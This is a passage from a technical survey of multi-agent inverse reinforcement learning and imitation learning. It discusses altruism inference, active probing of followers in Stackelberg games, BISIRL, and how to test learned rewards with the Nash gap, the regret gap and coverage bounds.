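$$\Delta(\pi) = \max_i \sum_s D\big(\pi_i(\cdot \mid s)\,\big\|\,\sigma_i(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad \sigma_i(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\lambda\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a_i)\big).$$

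It compares each agent's policy with that agent's soft response to the others. It uses only the values of actions under the sampled policies, so it doesn't need to compute an equilibrium or a best response.

The first test used random games with 512 states, three players at a time and four agents to draw them from. Every method received 200 trajectories of 1,000 steps, either from one group or divided among all four. The table gives the error in the altruism levels, scaled so that random guessing scores 1:

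| | Four groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| PORP with the policy stability gap | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| PORP with the best-response gap | 0.392 | 1.431 |
| DRP | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| MAMQL | – | 0.855 |
| MA-AIRL | – | 3.313 |

Villin and Dimitrakakis gave MAMQL and MA-AIRL the altruism formula and the true λ, but did not extend either method to several groups. The one-group column is therefore the fair comparison for both, and PORP's advantage over MAMQL is much smaller there.

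DRP's low error with one group is surprising, because the theory gives no guarantee in that case. The prior and the known limits on the rewards may be providing information that the recordings lack. In a second set of games, with four players, DRP became less accurate as the number of recordings grew, probably because fitting QREs to larger data sets is harder. Observing five groups instead of one helped a lot in those games. Adding still more groups had a drawback, since the same number of recordings left fewer for each group.

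The second test, which shows why the separation matters, used three simulated cooks who worked in pairs in a small kitchen. One got a reward for cooking, one for delivering and one for both, and all were either selfish or mildly hostile, with altruism levels between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the cooks' rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one cook with an artificial partner whose altruism level they could set anywhere from −8 to 8. They then compared the remaining cook's performance beside this partner with its performance beside a partner built from the true rewards.

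The average error in the cook's return was 0.025 when PORP was given all three pairs and 0.330 when it was given one. It was 0.450 for MAMQL and 0.548 for behaviour cloning. With MAMQL's rewards, raising the partner's altruism level did not help the cook and sometimes did harm, because the partner was acting on a wrong estimate of the cook's reward.

All these demonstrators were programs that followed the altruism formula, which assumes that agents know one another's intrinsic rewards and care equally about everyone. If the cook in the onion example liked one partner more than the other, there would be two altruism levels and one intrinsic reward to find, and the two equations could not determine all three.

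### When one policy can never be enough

An observer who takes part in the game can choose the other agents' opponent directly. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, studied a leader who commits to randomised strategies and learns a follower's payoffs from the responses. Bergerault and colleagues ask how much of the follower's reward such a leader needs to know. They judge a learned reward by the policy $\mu$ that the leader would choose with it:

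$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\mu) = \max_{\mu'} J(\mu') - J(\mu).$$

$J(\mu)$ is the leader's true return when the follower gives a soft best response to $\mu$. Unlike the Nash gap, which holds the opponent's policy fixed, $J(\mu)$ accounts for the follower's reaction. *Strategic identifiability* means that the data are sufficient to find a reward under which the leader chooses a nearly optimal policy. That reward can contain errors that don't affect the leader's choice, such as an added constant.

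A small example shows how even unlimited data can fail this test. Rangers patrol either a valley or some hills, and they earn 1 whenever a poacher goes to the hills, where there are few elephants. There are two possible kinds of poacher. One avoids the rangers, and the other shadows them because their tracks lead to animals. The table gives each poacher's gain from choosing the hills over the valley:

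| | Rangers in the valley | Rangers in the hills |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids rangers | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Shadows rangers | −0.5 | 0.5 |

If the rangers divide their time evenly, the average gain is zero for both kinds of poacher, and both go to the hills half the time, so recordings of this policy can never distinguish them. If the rangers always patrol the valley, then with λ = 4 the first kind goes to the hills 88% of the time and the second only 12%. The rangers need to know which kind they face, and they could find out by changing their patrol policy for a few weeks.

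Bergerault and colleagues prove that such a pair of rewards exists for every fixed leader policy. No method that observes only one pair of policies can guarantee a small loss with probability above one half, however many responses it records. This is a worst-case result, so a particular fixed policy may still reveal everything the leader needs to know about a particular follower.

### Choosing the next probe

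Bergerault and colleagues therefore let the leader change policy after every response. They assume a one-step game, a known λ and a follower whose reward is linear in known features, $r(a,b) = \theta^\top \phi(a,b)$, where $a$ is the leader's action and $b$ the follower's. The *Fisher information* measures how much one response to $\mu$ reveals about the weights:

$$I_\mu(\theta) = \lambda^2\, \mathrm{Cov}_b\big[\psi_\mu(b)\big], \qquad \psi_\mu(b) = \sum_a \mu(a)\,\phi(a,b).$$

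The covariance is over the follower's choices. It is large when the follower is undecided between actions with very different features, which is the same pattern as in the first table of this section. The algorithm works as follows:

```
input: features φ, rationality λ, number of rounds K

warm-up: play a planned mixture of leader actions that covers
         every way in which the follower's reward could vary
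θ ← weights that make the responses so far most likely

repeat K times
    G ← total information from all rounds so far, computed at θ
    μ ← the leader policy with the largest trace of G⁻¹ I_μ(θ)
    commit to μ and record one response
    θ ← weights that make all the recorded responses most likely

return θ
```

Multiplying by $G^{-1}$ gives new information more weight where the leader knows little. Suppose B is the leader at the junction and has recorded 500 encounters while going 20% of the time and 500 while always waiting. At the true payoffs, the rule would next have B go about 39% of the time. One encounter under this new policy counts 2.7 times as much as one more encounter under either earlier policy.

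No adaptive method can learn faster than a certain rate. Bergerault and colleagues construct a game with $d$ leader actions in which only one of them slightly influences the follower, so the leader has to spread its probes over all of them. If $d$ is at least 32 and $K$ at least $4d$, the expected loss in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{1}{44}\, R_{\max} \sqrt{\frac{d}{K}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the leader's largest possible reward. Their own algorithm's loss is, with high probability, at most of order $R_{\max}\, d/\sqrt K$, apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on λ and the size of the follower's weights. Both bounds shrink as $1/\sqrt K$, but they differ by a factor of $\sqrt d$, which is 10 for a reward with 100 features. The paper also states a bound on the average loss that would close this gap, but the theorem it cites gives only the larger bound.

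The guarantee requires a warm-up whose length grows exponentially with λ times the size of the follower's weights. A careful follower with strong preferences almost always picks the same action, so the leader learns little until it finds policies that make the follower's choices less predictable.

### Probing simulated poachers

Bergerault and colleagues tested the algorithm in a simulation of Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, based on recorded elephant movements. Rangers choose among 23 patrol schedules, and a poacher with λ ≈ 2.17 chooses among 23 locations. The poacher's reward has three features: the patrol's coverage of the location, the location's value, and the product of the two. The true weights are 0, 1 and −2/3, so full coverage reduces a location's value to the poacher by two thirds.

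Each method observed up to 1,600 poacher actions, and Bergerault and colleagues repeated the experiment with 50 random seeds. On the task used for training, active probing did about as well as the best method that learned from a fixed expert, without needing an expert. Its advantage was clearer when the rangers used the learned reward for ten new tasks with different priorities. It also did better than choosing a random policy every round or keeping one random policy throughout.

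The experiment does not test the case where a fixed policy reveals too little to determine the rewards. With 23 locations, the responses to one policy give 22 equations for three weights, which is usually enough, so the benefit of probing here is greater precision. The warm-up also mattered little. The theoretical formula gives a warm-up of roughly 100,000 rounds for this game, even ignoring its constants and logarithms, but the researchers used 50 or none.

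In a second simulation, most policies were uninformative because the leader had many actions and only the first affected the follower's reward. With 50 actions, each response to a policy that uses the first action 2% of the time provides about a thousandth as much information as a response to a policy that always uses it. Active probing learned the follower's single weight quickly, and its advantage over random policies grew with the number of actions. It could target the first action because the observer had supplied features that were zero for every other action. In practice, an observer may first have to find out which actions matter.

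Extending the method to games with several states is an open problem. The leader would have to steer play towards informative states as well as choose informative actions.

### Learning a reward while pursuing one's own

Probing for information is different from learning during ordinary interaction. BISIRL, the interactive method of Mao and colleagues, does the second. A learner plays against an expert whose reward it doesn't know, and tries to earn as much as possible from its own reward while inferring the expert's. The method has two levels:

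- The lower level fits the parameters $\theta_e$ of the expert's reward to the recorded interactions.
- The upper level adjusts parameters $\theta_l$, which describe the learner's own reward, to increase the true return that the learner collects.

Although the learner can already observe its own reward, Mao and colleagues still model that reward parametrically so that the two agents' policies always come from the same game.

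At each round, the learner plays its half of the current joint policy and records how the expert responds. It takes a few gradient steps on $\theta_e$, rising to five by round 10,000, and then one step on $\theta_l$. The upper gradient has to allow for the lower level's reaction:

$$\nabla f = \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_l} - \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_l\, \partial \theta_e} \left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_e^2}\right]^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_e}.$$

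$L$ measures how badly the model fits the recordings, and $f$ is minus the learner's return. The second term describes how the estimate of the expert's reward would shift if $\theta_l$ changed. The formula for this term holds the recordings fixed, although a different learner policy would have produced different ones. BISIRL therefore gives the learner no incentive to seek informative encounters, and the learner learns from whatever situations arise as it pursues reward.

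To avoid calculating these derivatives exactly, BISIRL changes all the parameters at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the results. Each comparison requires training two joint policies, whereas changing 100 parameters one at a time would require training 200. With this approximation, the computation for each gradient also grows in proportion to the length of a trajectory instead of its square.

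The $1/\sqrt K$ convergence rate applies to the average squared upper-level gradient over $K$ rounds. It concerns the learner's return and does not bound the error in the expert's inferred reward. The proof requires reward models with four continuous derivatives and bounded parameters. It assumes that the lower-level fit is convex, which is true for linear rewards under the paper's joint-choice model but generally not for neural networks. The learner must also observe the full state.

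There were four simulated experiments. In a deception game, two agents acting as one learner hide their target from an adversary. In the combat game StarCraft, the learner and the expert fight a stronger enemy together. In the third, a robot and a pedestrian cross paths, and in the fourth, a defender protects a network of eight machines from an attacker. The table shows the learner's average return:

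| | Both rewards known | BISIRL | Assumes a shared reward | Demonstrations for a fixed learner reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 5.03 | 4.84 | 7.59 | 13.09 |
| StarCraft | 19.01 | 18.87 | 18.94 | 17.56 |
| Robot and pedestrian | −20.22 | −21.09 | −54.20 | −101.45 |
| Network defence | −16.96 | −17.38 | −21.68 | −20.13 |

The aim is to match the first column, so a higher number is not necessarily better. Mao and colleagues computed both sides' policies from the learned rewards, so a learner can score well because its opponent is a poor imitation of the real expert. That probably explains the 13.09 in the deception game. BISIRL stays within 5% of the first column throughout, which is good evidence that it can recreate these interactions, but the test does not measure how its learner would do against the real expert.

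### Cost, safety and subjects who adapt

Bergerault and colleagues judge only the leader's final policy, so their analysis doesn't count the elephants lost while rangers try out bad patrols. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose one method that chooses the leader's actions only to learn about the follower, and another that also weighs the leader's own costs. They prove that both methods find the follower's true parameters with unlimited data. When costs are quadratic, the second method's policy also approaches the best one. These results don't bound the number of rounds, so a ranger service couldn't use them to estimate how much it would lose before getting a useful answer.

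Some information is dangerous to collect. At the junction, B's policy can reveal something about the −8 only if B sometimes enters the crossing when A might go too. Under the policy chosen by the information rule, one encounter in 20 would end in a crash. Khakpour and colleagues' recordings lacked this kind of information for most drivers. A driving simulator can supply dangerous encounters safely, but people may take more risks when they know nobody can get hurt.

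Learning through interaction can also become more dangerous before it becomes safer. In the robot and pedestrian experiment, policies based on the initial random rewards rarely led to collisions because both agents wandered about. As the reward estimates improved, the agents headed more directly for their goals and collided more often, until the learned rewards also reflected the need to avoid each other. Testing intermediate policies in simulation would avoid putting real pedestrians at risk during that phase.

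The information formulas also assume that the follower knows the leader's new policy at once, but real subjects may still be responding to the old one. Suppose the rangers switch from an even split to patrolling only the valley, and the poacher takes a month to notice. During that month the poacher still goes to the hills half the time, and the rangers would conclude that patrols don't affect where the poacher goes. Each probe has to last long enough for the subject to adjust, which makes 1,600 separate probes much harder to arrange in a real park than in a simulation.

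A follower who realises what the leader is doing has a reason to mislead the leader. A poacher could stay away from the best site until the rangers stop guarding it, and then return. The likelihood does not account for this deception, so more data would only make the wrong estimate look more certain. Repeating an early probe later in the experiment is a useful check, because a follower with stable rewards and no hidden plan should respond to the same policy in the same way. This check will not catch a poacher who keeps avoiding the site until the experiment ends.

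## Testing the learned rewards and policies

The observer needs tests that a wrong estimate would fail. The right test depends on whether the aim is to reproduce the behaviour, explain it or predict it under new conditions.

### A test for each aim

To check how well a model reproduces behaviour, the observer can leave some recordings out of training and compute the average log-probability that the fitted policies give to the actions in them. If a driver waits in 90% of encounters, the best possible score is −0.325 per choice, and a coin flip scores −0.693. Leaving out whole trajectories is better than leaving out single steps, because neighbouring steps are nearly copies of each other. Scoring joint actions also shows whether the model fails to capture coordination between agents. When two drivers take turns by an unrecorded traffic light, independent coin flips score −1.386 per encounter,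 while a model of the joint action scores −0.693.

This test only uses recorded states, so it misses small errors that gradually lead the agents somewhere else. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, measure the resulting loss by the *value gap*:

$$\mathrm{ValueGap}(\pi) = \max_i \big[J_i(\pi^E) - J_i(\pi)\big].$$

For games of $H$ steps, cloning the joint policy with an average error of ε per step provably keeps the value gap within order $\varepsilon H^2$. Matching the demonstrators' behaviour in simulation to within ε per step keeps the gap within order $\varepsilon H$. With ε = 0.01 and $H$ = 50, these bounds are 25 and 0.5, ignoring constants. The observer should therefore also run the learned policies together and compare how often they reach each state and take each action with how often the demonstrators do.

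Testing an explanation requires the true rewards, which usually means running the method on simulated demonstrators. The data cannot determine shaping, or scale if λ is unknown, so the comparison should remove both:

$$\min_{c \ge 0,\; \Phi_i}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(c\,\hat R_i(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi_i(s')] - \Phi_i(s) - R_i(s,a)\big)^2\Big].$$

This is a least-squares problem, solved separately for each agent. Added constants need no separate term, because a constant $\Phi_i$ produces one. Dividing the minimized error by its value at $c = 0$ gives 0 if the learned and true rewards are equivalent, and 1 if the learned reward is no better than a reward of zero. If the observer knew λ during fitting, $c$ should be fixed at 1.

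Pearson correlations, such as those reported for MA-AIRL, correct for differences in scale but not for shaping, so they can be very misleading. Suppose a driver is three moves from the exit and the true reward is 1 for the last move and 0 for the others. With γ = 0.9, a learned reward of 0.81 for the first move and 0 for the other two is equivalent to the true reward if it also includes small penalties for waiting after the first move. Yet its correlation with the true reward over the three moves is −0.5.

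The average in the formula should include actions that no agent took, because along a single path $\Phi_i$ can account for any difference between two rewards. Doing the comparison twice also helps, once with the other agents' recorded behaviour and once with all their possible actions. IESAR's rewards in the chicken game would pass the first comparison but fail the second.

The main tests for prediction are the Nash gap under the true rewards and play with new partners. To estimate the gap, the observer can hold all but one of the learned policies fixed, train a replacement for the remaining one from several starting points, and record the largest gain. This estimate may be lower than the true gap. Nobody knows the true rewards behind real recordings, so the observer can instead leave out every encounter with one partner, fit the model to the rest, and test how well it predicts play with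 that partner.

Bergerault and colleagues consider the Nash gap useful when the other agents will not adapt to a deviation, or when the learned policies are a starting point for further training towards an equilibrium. If the other agents will adapt, the leader's loss from the previous section is a better measure.

### Perfect imitation with a large Nash gap

A small game shows why matching returns is not enough. Driver A can join a queue behind B or push in front. If A queues, both drivers earn 1 at each of the next 10 steps. If A pushes in, B can hold its place or yield. If B holds, both are stuck and earn nothing. If B yields, A earns 4 and B loses 1 at each step. The real B would always hold, so the real A always queues, and the recordings contain no standoffs.

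| B's policy in a standoff | Returns of A and B when A queues | A's return from pushing in | Nash gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always holds (the real B) | 10, 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Holds half the time | 10, 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Always yields | 10, 10 | 40 | 30 |

The second row is what simple cloning gives if it chooses at random in states without data. A neural network might instead learn from ordinary driving that B should keep its distance, and so always yield. All three versions of B have the same held-out likelihood, returns and visit frequencies, so we could not tell them apart even with unlimited recordings of these drivers. But A gains from pushing in if B yields more than a quarter of the time, and it gains more on longer trips.

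Even if rewards are inferred first, the resulting policy can still be exploited. Suppose the fitted rewards reward B for yielding and penalise A for pushing in. The recorded behaviour is then an equilibrium, and the fitted B yields. A real driver who doesn't mind pushing in would gain 30 by doing so against this B.

Tang and colleagues split the gain from a deviation $\pi_i'$ into three parts, which for independent policies are

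$$J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi) = \big[J_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - J_i(\pi_i', \pi^E_{-i})\big] + \big[J_i(\pi_i', \pi^E_{-i}) - J_i(\pi^E)\big] + \big[J_i(\pi^E) - J_i(\pi)\big].$$

For a B who always yields, this is (40 − 0) + (0 − 10) + (10 − 10) = 30. The last bracket is the value gap, which imitation has reduced to zero. The first bracket compares how the learned and real partners respond after a deviation, which the recordings contain no information about.

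### Why regret is harder than value

Tang and colleagues study a mediator, such as a navigation app, that recommends actions to a group. Regret is the most that any agent can gain by disobeying, and the *regret gap* is the learned mediator's regret minus the demonstrated mediator's. With a single agent, the regret gap equals the value gap, because there are no partners to respond to a deviation. With several agents, Tang and colleagues construct a game where the learned mediator matches the demonstrated mediator's state and action frequencies exactly but has a regret of $H - 2$ instead of zero. Both agents share one reward and would benefit from the deviation, so a large regret can mean a missed opportunity as well as a vulnerability.

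Matching regret is more demanding than matching returns. If the learned and demonstrated mediators have equal regret under every possible reward, with every deviation allowed, they also have equal returns. Equal regret under only the true reward doesn't guarantee this. In a coordination game, for example, two equilibria can both have zero regret but different returns.

Tang and colleagues bound regret under two assumptions. *Coverage* means that the demonstrators spend at least a fraction β of their time in each state. *Recoverability* means that one wrong joint action lowers no agent's return by more than $u$, even after another agent has deviated. Under both assumptions, cloning has a regret gap of at most order $\varepsilon u H/\beta$. With ε = 0.01, $u$ = 2 and $H$ = 50, $\varepsilon u H$ is only 1, but in a game with 1,000 states β cannot exceed 0.001. The bound is then at least 1,000,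 although rewards between −1 and 1 already limit regret to 100.

Training in a simulator does not improve this bound, although it helps a single agent avoid the build-up of small errors. The agents can reach unfamiliar states in the simulator, but it provides no information about what the demonstrators would have done there.

Two algorithms remove the factor 1/β. MALICE gives more weight to demonstrated states that agents would visit more often after deviating, so it still needs some coverage. BLADES asks the expert what it would recommend in the states that deviations reach, so it needs no coverage. Both algorithms loop over every possible deviation. With 10 states and 3 actions, each agent has $3^{30}$ deviations, about 200 trillion. Tang and colleagues leave practical versions to future work.

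### What fixed recordings can support

Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, work out how many demonstrations imitation needs. Their main results assume a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions, and experts who play a Nash equilibrium. The Nash gap in these results is the sum of what each player could gain by changing only their own strategy.

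For cloning from $N$ trajectories, their bound on the gap is of order

$$\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2} \sqrt{\frac{|S|\,|A|}{N}},$$

apart from logarithms, where $|A|$ is the larger player's number of actions. The coefficient $C$ compares how often a player visits each state when exploiting the clones' mistakes with how often the recordings visit it. A state that takes up 1% of the recordings but half of the exploiter's time makes $C$ at least 50. If the exploiter reaches a state that the recordings never visit, $C$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

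A better proof would not remove this gap. For every method that learns from fixed recordings, Freihaut and colleagues construct a game in which the gap stays at $1/(1-\gamma)$ or more, however many recordings there are. Even complete knowledge of the transitions does not help in these games, whereas in Tang and colleagues' example, an observer who knows the transition rule can steer the agents back towards familiar states.

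Recordings that cover only the states a sensible opponent might visit can leave a clone open to exploitation. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a game of three states. Player 2 can move to a safe state with no reward or to a state where the two play a variant of matching pennies that favours player 1. Choosing matching pennies is a mistake against a competent player 1, so the experts never go there. The recordings therefore do not show how player 1 should play matching pennies, and player 2 can exploit the clone by going there. A standoff in the queue game is similar, because pushing in is a mistake against the real B but can help against a badly learned one.

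The relevant coefficient is therefore $C_{\max}$, which covers states reached by best responses to *any* policy the method might learn. Freihaut and colleagues prove that every method using fixed recordings needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case. Cloning needs at most on the order of $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$, ignoring the size of the game. Both bounds grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so no other method that uses only recordings can improve on cloning's worst-case dependence on ε. In practice, $C_{\max}$ is hard to calculate even for simple grid games.

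### Asking the demonstrators what they would do

If the experts will answer questions about any state, the learner no longer depends on which states the recordings cover. *Learning Equilibria from Data* proposes two ways to choose the questions. One of them, MAIL-BRO, uses an oracle that returns a best response to each learned policy. The learner plays against this response, queries the expert for an action in one of the states it reaches, and moves its policy towards the answer. The oracle requires access to the true rewards, or at least to a real opponent who is trying to win.

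MURMAIL avoids the oracle by training an opponent to seek out states where the learner disagrees most with the expert. Each iteration requires another round of reinforcement learning and more queries to the expert. In the later paper, MAIL-WARM explores in advance. For each state and time step, it trains one player to reach that state while the expert controls the other. It then records play under these exploratory policies and clones the expert's responses.

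| Method | What it needs | Expert data for a Nash gap of ε | If ε is halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning fixed recordings | Finite $C_{\max}$ | order $1/\varepsilon^2$, times $C_{\max}^2$ | 4 times as much |
| MAIL-BRO | Expert answers and a best-response oracle | order $1/\varepsilon^4$ | 16 times as much |
| MURMAIL | Expert answers | order $1/\varepsilon^8$ | 256 times as much |
| MAIL-WARM | Expert answers | order $1/\varepsilon^2$ | 4 times as much |

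The table leaves out factors for the size of the game. For MAIL-WARM, these are $H^7 |S|^3 |A|^3$. With 72 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about $2 \times 10^{16}$ questions, even without constants and logarithms. It is useful for comparing how the number of questions grows, but not for planning an experiment.

Freihaut and colleagues tested the methods on a 3-by-3 grid where two players race to a corner, a game with 72 states. Cloning's Nash gap stayed constant however much data it received. The gap was smaller when the recordings mixed several equilibria, because those recordings covered more states. Both MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM reduced the gap as they made more queries, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer.

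The experts in these tests were programs that could be queried in any state. A human driver would have to predict what they would do in a standoff they have never experienced, and might be wrong. Staging the standoff would give better evidence but would raise the safety problems described in the previous section.

Similarity between states can reduce the need for questions. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) assume that rewards and transitions, averaged over the expert opponent's actions, are linear in known features. Cloning then only has to cover the relevant features, not every state. If B has held its place in similar disputes, that experience can also guide it in a standoff.

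The features must still describe the game well enough. If every state and action had the same features, coverage would be perfect, but the model could not distinguish a standoff from an empty road. Viano and colleagues also give a method that queries the expert. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of features, not the number of states. A neural-network version clearly outperformed behavior cloning on Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4.

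### What exact matching guarantees

*Matching Multiple Experts* studies demonstrators at a Nash equilibrium in general games. It proves that policies matching all of the demonstrators' state and action frequencies also form a Nash equilibrium if the demonstrators visit every state, because the frequencies then determine the policy everywhere. If some states go unvisited, perfectly matched policies can still have a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, as in the queue game.

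Matching state frequencies alone is not enough, even if the demonstrators visit every state. The paper gives a three-state cooperative game in which the demonstrators' policies and the learned policies visit each state equally often but take different actions. The demonstrators earn an average of 2/3 per step, while the learned policies lose 1 per step. At γ = 0.9, their returns are about 6.7 and −10. Learned policies can therefore match recordings of positions and still fail completely, unless the positions reveal the actions.

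*Matching Multiple Experts* proves that calculating the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given imitation error is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even for a known one-step game between two players. The observer can still test a particular set of policies. If the rewards and transitions are known, calculating the Nash gap of those policies requires solving only one ordinary single-agent problem for each agent.

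The paper also gives a useful upper bound when each demonstrator's policy is a best response to *anything* the others might do. With $n$ agents and a cloning error of ε, the gap is then at most

$$\frac{2n\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For two agents, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 4, while the largest possible gap is 20. The queue game does not satisfy the condition, because A's best choice depends on what B would do. The general bound adds a term for how much best responses change when the other agents' policies change slightly. That term can be large. In one game, an arbitrarily small cloning error in a rarely visited state changes a player's best response in every state. Entropy bonuses should reduce this term because they make responses change more smoothly.

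The same problem arises with large populations. *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) bounds the loss in performance in terms of the cloning error, without assuming that rewards or transitions change smoothly. Its bound on how much an agent could gain by deviating needs such assumptions and includes the factor $(1 + L_P + L_E)^H$, where $L_P$ and $L_E$ measure how strongly the transitions and the expert react to changes in the population. If $L_P + L_E = 0.1$, this factor is about 117 when $H = 50$ steps. For adversarial imitation, the corresponding bound grows only as $H^2$.

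### From policies to rewards

These coverage, query and matching results concern imitation, so they are about policies and do not establish whether an inferred reward is right. They are still a reason for caution in reward inference, because an observer who puts no restrictions on the reward knows no more about unvisited states than an imitator does.

Assumptions about the rewards can make up for situations missing from the recordings. If the observer of the queue game knows that all drivers dislike losing their place, the forward step will predict that B holds, even though no recording contains a standoff. Predicting behavior in unrecorded situations is the main advantage of an inferred reward over a cloned policy, but the predictions are only as reliable as the assumptions.

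Tang and colleagues warn that a learned reward can explain the demonstrations and still have other equilibria that are not equilibria under the true payoffs, a problem also seen in the stag hunt.

The earlier guarantees for rewards also rest on assumptions. Freihaut and Ramponi assume equilibrium play, Fu and colleagues assume utility matching, and Bergerault and colleagues assume a one-step game with a known λ. Even with these guarantees, the reward still needs to be tested with partners or rules that were absent from the training data.

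### Diagnosing a failed run

When a run fails, it helps to change one part at a time, holding the rewards fixed while checking the solver and holding the policies fixed while checking a classifier.

| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminators stuck at 0.5 | The policies match the demonstrations; or the classifiers are too weak, or cannot detect coordination because each receives only one agent's action | Train a new, larger classifier on joint actions and test it on held-out recordings and fresh simulated play. If it also stays near 0.5, imitation has probably succeeded. A MA-GAIL classifier then no longer provides a useful reward, while MA-AIRL's reward network still may. |
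| Rewards oscillate while policies jump | The solver is cycling; the reward steps are too large; or an equilibrium disappears as the rewards change | Freeze the rewards and continue solving. If the policies cycle, make smaller policy moves. If they settle, solve again from several starting policies just before and just after the jump. Different results for the same rewards mean that the game has several equilibria and needs a selection rule. |
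| Seeds agree on behaviour but not on rewards | The rewards differ by shaping or scale; or the recordings do not determine payoffs against unseen actions | Remove shaping and scale, then compare the rewards again. If they still differ, use each one to predict play with a new partner. Collect data where the predictions disagree, or restrict the reward. |
| Good play only with the original partners | The policies depend on a shared convention; they fail in unvisited states; or the rewards fit only the original partners' behaviour | Pair agents from different training runs, train a new opponent to exploit each policy, and start some episodes in unvisited states. Then solve the game again with the learned rewards and a new partner. If the new policies also fail, the rewards or the choice of equilibrium are probably at fault. |
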